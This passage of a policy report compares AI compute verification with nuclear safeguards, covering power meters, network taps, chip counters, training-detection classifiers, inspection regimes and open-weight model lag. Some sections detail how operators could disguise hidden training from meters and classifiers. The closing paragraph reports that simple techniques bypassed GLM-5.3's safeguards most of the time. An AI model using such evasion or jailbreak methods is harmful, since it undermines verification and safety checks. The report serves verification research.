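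In the third method, inspectors record the pattern of power use or network traffic that a declared job should produce, and count the chip-hours that match it instead of estimating operations. This depends on being able to tell one kind of work from another.

All three methods need meters that the operator cannot bypass. A few ordinary electricity meters can cover a whole data centre, but they also count the power used by cooling, networks and other processors. Meters on individual chips would be more precise, but could require changes to thousands of servers. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Baker and colleagues borrow some measures from the IAEA, including tamper-evident packaging and inspectors who read the instruments on site. The owner could open a random sample of the devices to check that they contain nothing unauthorised.

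### How much a power meter can rule out

The second method fails if the energy per operation is too uncertain. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the authors calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss and took measurements on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. They divided the energy into three parts:

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

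The meter measures only total energy. Across the calculations tested, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mainly because they used numbers of different precision. Even at a fixed precision of 16 bits, it varied by a factor of two.

Kimpson and colleagues assumed a perfect meter and calculated the most hidden work it could miss, as a share of what the chip can do at its rated speed. They also calculated how this limit falls as inspectors learn more or make further assumptions. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

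| What inspectors know or assume | Upper limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran, and at the declared precision | 116% of capacity |
| Its energy use, from running it again under the same conditions | 34% |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the AI models tested | 7.1% |
| The chip was never cold, which narrows the range for overhead | 5.9% |

The first limit exceeds 100 percent because an A100 can work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. This is a worst case that a real operator might not reach. In an experiment, however, Kimpson and colleagues performed hidden work equal to 41 percent of capacity while matching the energy of an honest run. A meter alone can therefore miss far too much hidden work.

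The lower figures depend on requirements that are hard to meet. To rerun the declared work under the same conditions, inspectors must know the chip's clock speed, and nobody yet has a deployable way to observe it independently. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 100 percent. The third row also depends on an assumption about what a cheat would want to compute. The measurements came from individual A100s, mostly one card, using the chip's own energy counter. A whole data centre with shared cooling and power supplies would be harder to measure.

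A power meter may be better at detecting a large training run than at measuring its size. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the detector found at least 96 percent of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. But all the recordings were simulated, and other work with a regular rhythm can also trigger the detector.

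### Network records and counters on the chip

Inspectors could also watch the data that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a tap on every wire between the cluster and the outside world. The tap calculates a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later ask the operator for the original data from a chosen period. If it doesn't match the stored hash, the operator has changed or withheld something.

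The hash does not reveal the data, so the operator can keep it secret until an audit. In the audit, a secure facility checks whether the declared work explains the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues say that this can convince inspectors that a cluster did no undeclared work, but they do not cover the search for undeclared clusters.

The hashes also reduce the problem of the missed period. Inspectors still can't measure last month's computation, but they can check the record of it against evidence that the operator could not have changed since. This is the nearest thing a data centre has to continuity of knowledge. It depends on the operator keeping the original data and on a complete set of taps, just as the IAEA depends on cameras that cover every exit. Even then, traffic in and out of the data centre may reveal little about a long training run that sends nothing out until it finishes. Cankaya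 says in a research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, that inspectors could also place taps inside the data centre, where they would capture traffic between chips.

A counter on each chip would be more direct. Like the odometer in a car, it would keep a running total, so an inspector who missed three months could still read how much computing the chip had done. The H100 already contains counters for operations, memory access, network traffic and power. But Ansari considers them a weak basis for inspection because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and users can access them through the chip's firmware.

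Ansari describes two stronger designs. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would occupy less than 1 percent of an H100, though Ansari doubts that such small circuits have enough room for protection against attack. The other design puts a separate processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would monitor every instruction and all data entering and leaving the chip, and could avoid counting repeated work twice. An enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but all the chip's traffic would have to pass through it, and nobody has published an estimate of how much that would slow the chip.

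Ansari argues that both counters should meet the IAEA's standard, under which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. They would not have to be impossible to break. A broken counter would be like a broken seal, except that inspectors could not remeasure what it had been counting.

### A worked example with 100,000 chips

The following is an illustrative calculation, not a published estimate. It takes a site with 100,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and closes the balance after 90 days:

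100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 90 = 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the standard error of the balance is 5 percent of this total, it comes to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The error alone is larger than the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. With the same chances of detection and false alarm as for plutonium, the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is again 3.29 times the standard error:

E = 3.29 × 0.05 × 3.1 × 10²⁶ = 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

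An operator could therefore train a model at the EU threshold without much risk that the balance would reveal it, because the training would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 16 percent. The table shows how *E* changes with the size of the site, the balance period and the error.

| H100s | Balance period | Error | Total work possible (FLOP) | *E* (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
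| 10,000 | 90 days | 5% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 100,000 | 90 days | 5% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 million | 90 days | 5% | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 5.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 90 days | 1% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 30 days | 5% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 7 days | 5% | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |

The balance works at 10,000 chips, where *E* is about half the EU threshold, but not at a million, where *E* is five times the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest sites are therefore the hardest to check, as they are for plutonium.

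The site with 100,000 chips still does better than Rokkasho. Its *E* is five times the EU threshold, while Rokkasho's at full capacity would be 27 times the significant quantity, even with an assumed error of only 1 percent. This is because the data centre's whole output in 90 days is 31 times the threshold, while Rokkasho's yearly output would be more than 800 significant quantities. The advantage disappears with a lower threshold, since the data centre's *E* is 51 times the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for the ban in MIRI's draft treaty.

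Closing the balance more often is easier at a data centre than at a plutonium plant, because nobody has to stop the machines or estimate what is inside them. With a 5 percent error, a site with 100,000 chips would need a balance every 17 days to bring *E* just below the EU threshold, and a site with a million chips would need one every 42 hours.

Frequent balances are less useful against a slow run. A hidden training run that uses about 3 percent of the site each week passes 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and each weekly balance has only a 16 percent chance of raising an alarm. As at Rokkasho, adding the balances together helps only with random errors. If the weekly errors are independent, *E* for the 90 days falls from 5.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a wrong assumption about utilisation or energy per operation would push every week's balance in the same direction.

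The formula also overstates what inspectors can detect, because it treats the error as random. In Kimpson and colleagues' analysis, much of the uncertainty comes from conditions that the operator controls. Their limit of 5.9 percent, applied to the full rated speed of these 100,000 chips, is 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the value of *E* above. But an operator who could keep hidden work within that limit would run no extra risk of an alarm. At the 41 percent they demonstrated, the hidden work would be 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as the whole site normally performs in that time. These figures are only a rough guide, because they apply A100 results to the H100.

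An alarm would also be harder to resolve at a data centre. When the IAEA has an ambiguous result, it can have the plant take a new inventory, which is slow and expensive but gives a fresh measurement. Data centre inspectors would have to ask for explanations, rerun some of the declared work or interview staff. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could demand a temporary shutdown in an extreme case. This would stop any hidden run still in progress, but it would not show what had run in the previous quarter.

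### Which methods are ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods of AI governance on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" methods have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no basic research. Methods that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" methods are still only concepts. The table lists the methods that are relevant to the balance.

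| Method | What it helps to measure | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Number of chips | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Number of chips | Near-term |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Declared work | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Overall activity | Currently deployable for rough estimates |
| Proof of training, based on saved copies of the weights | Declared work | Requires R&D |
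| Operation counters on the chip | Total work | Requires R&D |

Ansari's main finding is that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. A national regulator can use billing records, but a treaty would need counters on chips and proof of training, which are both still research projects. Physical inspection is the main exception. It is useful for a treaty and ready now, but it covers only the side of the balance that was already easy to measure. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so secret projects may be further ahead.

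They are also eight months old, and some of the research has advanced since. In April, Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of training gives a false alarm. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has now tested such detection on a real chip, using a clamp-on sensor to record the supply current of one H200, the H100's successor, for 23.4 hours. A program learned how the current behaved during declared work and raised an alarm when it departed from that pattern. The program caught all 188 test episodes in which the chip secretly switched to training, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

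This is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The test also used only a small model, and the program's accuracy depended on the quality of the recordings it started from. When Kimpson left idle time out of those recordings, the program raised an alarm during nearly all the idle time. With another faulty set, it missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

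Amodo Design, a hardware company, hosted the H200 for that experiment and provided one for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Other groups are working on network taps. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system that companies could add to existing data centres. Taps would record the evidence, and each side would then rerun samples of the work on computers it trusts and compare the results. The paper includes resource accounting among the supporting measures, so the balance would be one check among several. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports growing interest in small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts.

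Companies may develop some parts sooner because they want them for their own reasons. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, says that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods, and that Anthropic has promised a prototype that signs a model's outputs. Customers would value proof of which version is running. It would also help inspectors confirm declared inference, but it would not show what else the chips had done. None of these projects has yet closed a compute balance for a whole data centre.

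Estimates of how long this will take depend on the method. Ansari cites 18 months to four years to develop counters on chips, and another four years before enough chips contain them. If work had begun in April 2026, they would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Governments could insist on the counters while chip manufacturing is concentrated, but Ansari estimates that this concentration could end between 2032 and 2036. *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin School, says more optimistically that checking compliance with AI rules in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. That seems plausible for taps and sensors, which companies can fit to existing chips, but built-in counters would not cover the millions of chips already in use.

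## Telling permitted from forbidden use of declared chips

An inspector with a complete list of chips and accounts that balance would still have to find out what kind of work the chips did. Nuclear inspectors face the same question at an enrichment plant, where one set of centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. They can usually answer it because enrichment changes the uranium itself.

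### How inspectors check an enrichment plant

A country could misuse a declared enrichment plant by removing part of the product, which inspectors look for by weighing cylinders and checking that all the uranium is accounted for. It could also enrich uranium further than it declared, or run undeclared uranium through the machines between visits. To detect either of these, inspectors need to know what has been in the pipes.

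The IAEA's online enrichment monitor, which the agency began using at Natanz in Iran in 2016, counts the gamma rays that come through the wall of a pipe from uranium-235 in the gas inside. It also records the pressure and temperature of the gas, from which inspectors can work out the total uranium in the pipe. The gamma-ray count and the total uranium together give the enrichment.

Inspectors also wipe floors and equipment with cotton cloths. A little gas escapes in any plant and settles as dust, and each particle keeps the enrichment the gas had when it escaped. Laboratories can measure the enrichment of individual particles, so a plant that made highly enriched uranium for a week and then went back to making reactor fuel would probably leave evidence.

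The centrifuge halls are harder to inspect because owners keep the design of their machines secret. In 1983 the countries developing centrifuges agreed on a compromise with the IAEA. Inspectors may enter a hall a limited number of times a year, within two hours of asking, to check that nobody has changed the pipework. That gives the operator enough time to cover sensitive equipment but not enough to reconnect a cascade, which is a linked group of centrifuges.

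Both kinds of check worked at Iran's Fordow plant in January 2023. During an unannounced inspection, the agency found two cascades connected in a way that Iran had not declared. Samples from the plant contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 percent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations in enrichment during a change of set-up, and a few months later the agency said it had no further questions at that stage.

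Inspectors can measure how close uranium is to weapon grade and compare the result with the country's declaration, but the enrichment level does not show what the country wants the uranium for. A standard safeguards agreement allows any enrichment that the country declares, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium.

### Why chips keep no record of their work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares chips to centrifuges. The same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for reactors or, if the owner runs it for longer and in a different arrangement, for bombs. The same chips can also train a useful model or a dangerous one, but the difference is in the code and data, which the next job overwrites.

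Training a model, answering customers' queries and simulating the weather all use the same arithmetic circuits and memory. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular simulation or financial modelling.

The rule also determines which uses inspectors have to tell apart. Scher and colleagues want to halt dangerous advances in AI while people keep access to current systems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which declared chips may run existing models but not train large new ones. Inspectors would then need to distinguish training from all other uses. Other rules would allow some large training runs and forbid others. Shavit's examples include limits on the total compute, on training data that contains code for cyberattacks, and on how well the finished model may score in a test.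 To enforce these limits, inspectors would have to know what the model was learning.

### Shavit's scheme: snapshots, samples and re-runs

Shavit assumes the chip owner is willing to cheat only if it can still appear to comply. Shavit's scheme makes the chip leave a trace like the one uranium leaves naturally.

While a large model is training, each chip holds part of its weights in memory. Under the scheme, the chip's built-in software pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copies those weights into storage that the owner controls. The chip also computes a hash of the copy and stores the hash where the owner cannot alter it. The owner can therefore keep the weights secret for the time being but cannot later substitute different ones.

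Inspectors then choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. An owner who doesn't want foreign inspectors in the building could send the chosen chips to a neutral site.

For every hash, the owner must produce a training transcript that explains it. The transcript contains the training settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights saved during the run. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors repeat only some segments. They start from one saved copy, feed in the recorded data, and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy. They do this on a small cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so that the owner's data does not leak.

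The table gives Shavit's estimate of how many chips inspectors must examine each year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end.

| Training run | Owner has 1,000 H100s | Owner has 100,000 | Owner has 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Too few chips to finish in a year | 60 | 6,020 |

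Large runs are easier to catch because they occupy more of the owner's chips. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. The number of inspections rises with the world's total computing power. For about 50 million H100 equivalents, the same formula gives roughly 380,000 inspections a year. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, would need ten times as many.

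These figures apply only to runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a snapshot from the first half could also come from a lawful run that stopped before exceeding the limit. However, Shavit assumes that the chips work at their peak speed. Real runs are slower and need more chip-days, so inspectors would have a better chance of sampling one of the chips involved.

The re-run is the less certain part. Small hardware errors make two runs of the same training diverge, so inspectors must accept an approximate match. Researchers had already found ways to fake transcripts that passed the earliest version of the test. Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem and suggested that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

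The scheme also has a gap, because Shavit found no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing exempt work such as climate modelling. Until someone finds one, owners would have to leave some chips outside the scheme, and inspectors could vouch only for the chips that owners let them monitor.

### Re-running the work and tapping the network

Baker and colleagues propose ways to check the exempt chips. Like a training run, a long physics simulation saves its state from time to time, so inspectors can repeat the stretch between two saved states. For work that consists of many separate items, such as screening possible drugs, they can repeat a sample. The owner could also move such work to ordinary processors, or show inspectors everything if it isn't sensitive. These options shrink Shavit's gap, though inspectors would need a separate test for each common type of program.

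Re-running a segment shows that the record is consistent, but an owner might construct a consistent record of work the chips never did. Baker and colleagues therefore add constraints on what counts as a valid record. For example, the starting weights must come from a random-number generator that inspectors can check, and the data must be in a random order. A model also tends to do unusually well on data it has just seen, so inspectors can test each saved copy of the model for this. Researchers have tested these constraints in only a few experiments, and Baker and colleagues accept that someone may find new ways around them.

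Network taps provide evidence that doesn't come from the owner's files. A tap between servers would have to handle about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so taps could store only random samples. A tap between individual chips would have to handle at least ten times as much, and manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to fit it.

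Inspectors would then repeat some of the sampled calculations on secured chips and check that the traffic fits the declared program. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to check the traffic, but they call the problem unsolved. Inspectors could predict the traffic from the program, or try to reconstruct the program from the traffic. If the problem were solved, taps could reveal both a false declaration and a large undeclared job, because both involve traffic that the declared program would not produce.

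### Recognising training from the outside

A less demanding approach is to classify workloads by outward signs such as power use, network traffic and processor activity, without looking at the code. Ansari reports that classifiers using these signs have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, in data centres where nobody was trying to hide anything. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no systematic test of this approach against an operator who disguised the work.

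Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published one in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models. Then, over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them.

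The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time overall. When the person disguising the work had studied an earlier version, the classifier caught 43 to 87 percent of the disguises it had not seen before. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of it. That is encouraging because all frontier training uses many chips, but the largest machines in the test had eight chips.

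Training is hard to disguise completely because it takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and an operator can spread out the extra work but not avoid it.

The accuracy figures look less impressive when training is rare. The classifier raised a false alarm in about 3 percent of the samples that contained no training. If one sample in a hundred at a site contained training, only about a quarter of the alarms would be right. Inspectors could set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but they would miss more training. The readings come from the chip itself, so Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the owner cannot falsify the readings.

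Meters outside the chip avoid that problem. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data to test whether their detector could find the rhythm of training when it was hidden in eight different ways. Only one disguise greatly weakened the detector, which still caught at least 87 percent of those runs within a day. In small training experiments, that disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent, so an operator using it would have roughly two to four times as many chip-days to explain. On a real chip, Kimpson and colleagues flagged at least 99.9 percent of the recording windows that contained forbidden training, including training under five kinds of disguise.

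These tests have made the complaint that nobody has tried classifiers against someone trying to cheat mostly out of date, though it still holds for whole data centres. Better accuracy would not help with rules that permit some training. Baker and colleagues consider workload classification too coarse on its own, because it can tell training from inference but not a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

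### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

The distinction between training and inference is clearest in pre-training, when a model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning, which developers use later to improve skills such as programming and mathematics, the model produces its own training material. It uses ordinary inference to attempt a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

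Inference can be a large share of the work. If training takes three times as much computation per token as generation, and a developer trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. But chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train. If they reach 10 percent of peak speed while generating and 40 percent while training, generation takes 57 percent of the chip time. If the developer also discards three of every four attempts, generation takes 84 percent. These percentages are illustrative, and real ones vary with the model and the task.

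The two kinds of work can happen in different places. One data centre could generate attempts while another updates the weights, with only text and new copies of the model passing between them. An inspector at the first site would see chips running a finished model, as they do when serving customers, and a detector that looks for the regular pattern of training would find little. The European Union's threshold counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, so it includes the compute used to generate attempts, but nothing on the chips identifies that work as training.

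Reinforcement learning also weakens the checks on declared training. Shavit proposed that owners commit to their training data before a run, so that they could not invent a training history afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the data during the run, so owners cannot commit to it beforehand. Baker and colleagues rely on a requirement for a random order, which fails for the same reason.

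Inspectors would therefore have to follow the outputs. The traffic fingerprints in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* could help, since an auditor could ask for the original text and see whether it went to customers or to another data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* includes two further checks. Owners would keep their training data so that inspectors could look for machine-written text, and software would scan users' prompts and the models' answers for signs of forbidden research. Scanning might also reveal reinforcement learning, but it would mean monitoring every user's conversations.

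### Proving that a site only runs finished models

If a site claims to do only inference, an inspector can rerun the declared model on a recorded question and compare the new answer with the recorded one. Until recently this comparison was only approximate. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result, and different chips and programs add in different orders. Inspectors had to tolerate small differences, which left some room for undeclared work.

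*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that most of these differences are not random. If the operator reports the type of chip, the software versions, how it divides the model among chips and how many requests it processes together, an inspector can reproduce the result bit for bit, so the check either passes or fails. The exception was some routines for compressed models, in which the order of addition varies from one run to the next.

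The inspector doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, and tested it on all the layers of a small open model. This matters between rivals, because an inspector may not trust chips that the other side supplied. But an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that such imitation is around 10,000 times slower than the real chip, so it would suit only small samples.

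Hardware can also certify which model produced an answer. The model runs in a protected part of the machine, which signs the result. Ansari rates this as near-term because Nvidia already builds the protection into its H100 and B200 chips. However, Ansari found that none of the four big AI services examined offered it to customers. A regulator that required it could expect compliance in two or three years.

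Neither method rules out other work on the same site, for which inspectors still need the balance of chip-days.

Another option is to make large-scale training physically difficult. Training a large model requires fast links between thousands of chips, while inference needs far less communication. These links are the closest a data centre comes to a physical difference between the two uses. Shavit suggests restricting them on chips that owners want to exempt, but leaves open how inspectors would later confirm the restriction. Inspectors could start by tracing the cables, much as they would check the pipework in a centrifuge hall. They would also need to monitor the site's outgoing traffic, because a site without fast links could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning elsewhere.

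### The general-purpose objection

All these checks rest on the assumption that an agency modelled on nuclear safeguards is worth building. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes this on three grounds.

The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology. The bomb is the use of nuclear fission that dominates international politics, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has applications in nearly every industry, and anyone can download and modify many advanced models. Even armed forces will probably use AI mostly for things like decision support. The essay accepts that AI might help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, but considers that risk uncertain. It adds that having more physics PhDs would also make such weapons easier to obtain, yet governments do not regulate degrees like weapons.

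Second, AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken them to China despite export controls, and Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms can also make up for a shortage of chips. The essay describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. If freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, countries have less reason to collect restricted chips, and controlling the leading companies achieves little.

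The third argument is that nuclear weapons and AI differ in strategic value. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually, like engines or electricity. Superintelligence might be an exception, but the essay calls it an ambiguous and unproven concept.

AI Frontiers concludes that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical measures. It proposes building instead on existing bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the American drug regulator and the United Nations agencies for aviation and telecommunications.

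The first argument is the strongest one against the checks in this section. An enrichment plant has a handful of customers and makes one product, so an inspector who finds the wrong enrichment level has found something important. In a data centre, nearly everything an inspector examines will be lawful, and companies would have to expose a lot of confidential work so that inspectors could look for a very small amount of forbidden work. The argument about substitutes is also serious, but it counts against relying on scarcity more than against checking use. As for the alternatives, standards bodies help governments pursue a shared goal, such as preventing aircraft collisions, but they are not designed to catch a government that secretly breaks its promises.

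### Inspecting only the large clusters

Shavit, like Baker and colleagues, responds to the wide range of AI uses by narrowing what inspectors look at. Shavit leaves out personal computers, because policing them would mean watching individual citizens. Baker and colleagues leave out anything smaller than months of work on thousands of chips, which would exempt schools, hospitals and most companies from inspection. They say governments could raise the limit to hundreds of thousands of chips.

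This settles the question for most users, but not for most uses, because the big clusters that train frontier models also serve many of the customers and run much of the research. Inspectors still have to tell these activities apart inside those clusters. This approach also means accepting that some harmful work is too small to cover, including running a finished model on a few chips.

### Inspectors with access to everything

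In a later essay on the same site, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) take almost the opposite approach. They argue that the search for methods that protect secrets has made the problem look harder than it is. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would each admit the other's inspectors to its leading AI companies. Inspectors could walk around the laboratories and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

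Most of the records already exist, since companies log their experiments and many record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what they are for, using AI systems to help read the logs. They could then enforce rules that they could not check by measuring power use, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research unsupervised, or limits on which skills developers may improve. They could also track how much inference a company does for its own purposes, which would reveal reinforcement learning.

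Proposed agreements often rely on people. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven would use on-site inspectors, while only four would use checks built into chips. A secret project also needs staff, who might disclose it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, though they warn that projects may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work.

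Whole-lab inspection would settle many of the ambiguities above, because an inspector who can read the code and question its author could probably tell a weather model from a language model. It would work less well if the company kept a second set of records or the state moved a small team elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja reply that inspectors could compare chip makers' sales with the chips they find.

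The greater difficulty is secrecy. Choussat and Khoja say that AI companies already leak so much that admitting a rival's inspectors would change little. This is only partly convincing, because occasional theft gives a rival much less than permanent permission to read everything. They also note that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand, but those inspectors were taking an inventory, and the hosts kept the warheads covered to hide their design. Centrifuge owners insisted on similar protection in 1983. Governments have rarely given a rival the access that whole-lab inspection requires, although they might if they became frightened enough of AI.

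*The Closing Window* (2026) treats full visibility of this kind as a fallback for states that do not trust technical monitoring. Its last resort is for states to switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Shutting chips down would be far easier to verify than any rule about use, since a chip without power computes nothing, but states would lose all the lawful work those chips could do.

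## What the count misses once a model exists

Each nuclear weapon needs its own plutonium, so a state that wants a hundred bombs has to make or steal a hundred times as much as it would for one. But a developer trains an AI model only once, and anyone who then has the weights file can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than the training took. Copying and running the model add nothing to the training compute that a threshold limits.

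### One training run, many copies

The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026. It trained the model on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips for about two months, or roughly 240,000 chip-days, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run would have used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the European Union's threshold.

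Running the model takes much less compute than training it. Large 4 has a trillion weights, which fill a terabyte at one byte each. Six Blackwell chips have enough memory for that, and a standard server with eight leaves room for working data. Training therefore took 500 times as many chips as running one copy does, and 30,000 times as many chip-days as one copy uses in a day.

| Bombs, or installed copies | Plutonium at 8 kg a bomb | Chip-days to train the model | Chips to run the copies |
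|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 kg | 240,000 | 8 |
| 100 | 800 kg | 240,000 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 80 tonnes | 240,000 | 80,000 |

One copy can also serve many people. Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its weights for each token, which takes about 10¹¹ operations. At 10 percent of peak speed, eight chips could generate 20,000 tokens a second, enough for 400 conversations at 50 tokens a second each.

The Chinese developer Moonshot has published a larger model, Kimi K3, with 2.78 trillion weights. According to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the weights take up 5.56 terabytes at two bytes each, and just over 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold them. Copying the file over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 75 minutes.

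Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips or tokens it used to train K3. An outsider can read the number of weights from the published file, but calculating training compute also requires the number of tokens. K3 uses about 104 billion weights per token, so its training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP if Moonshot trained it on more than 16 trillion tokens.

### How far open models trail the closed ones

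Models with downloadable weights are called open-weight models. The most capable models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights and let customers use the models over the internet. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each open model trails by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

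Other estimates are of the same order. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results are probably a better measure of the lag. Results published by Amazon (2026) show a similar difference between public and private tests. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 percent and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, the best open model, Amazon's own Ergo, scored 20.5 and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6.

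For safeguards, how far open models lag behind closed ones in a particular dangerous skill matters more than their average lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

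GLM-5.3 shows how little time a lag like this gives defenders. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could break into software on its own from start to finish, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the open GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues published the paper for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but an American government centre had separately assessed the model's cyber skills that month and also rated them highly.

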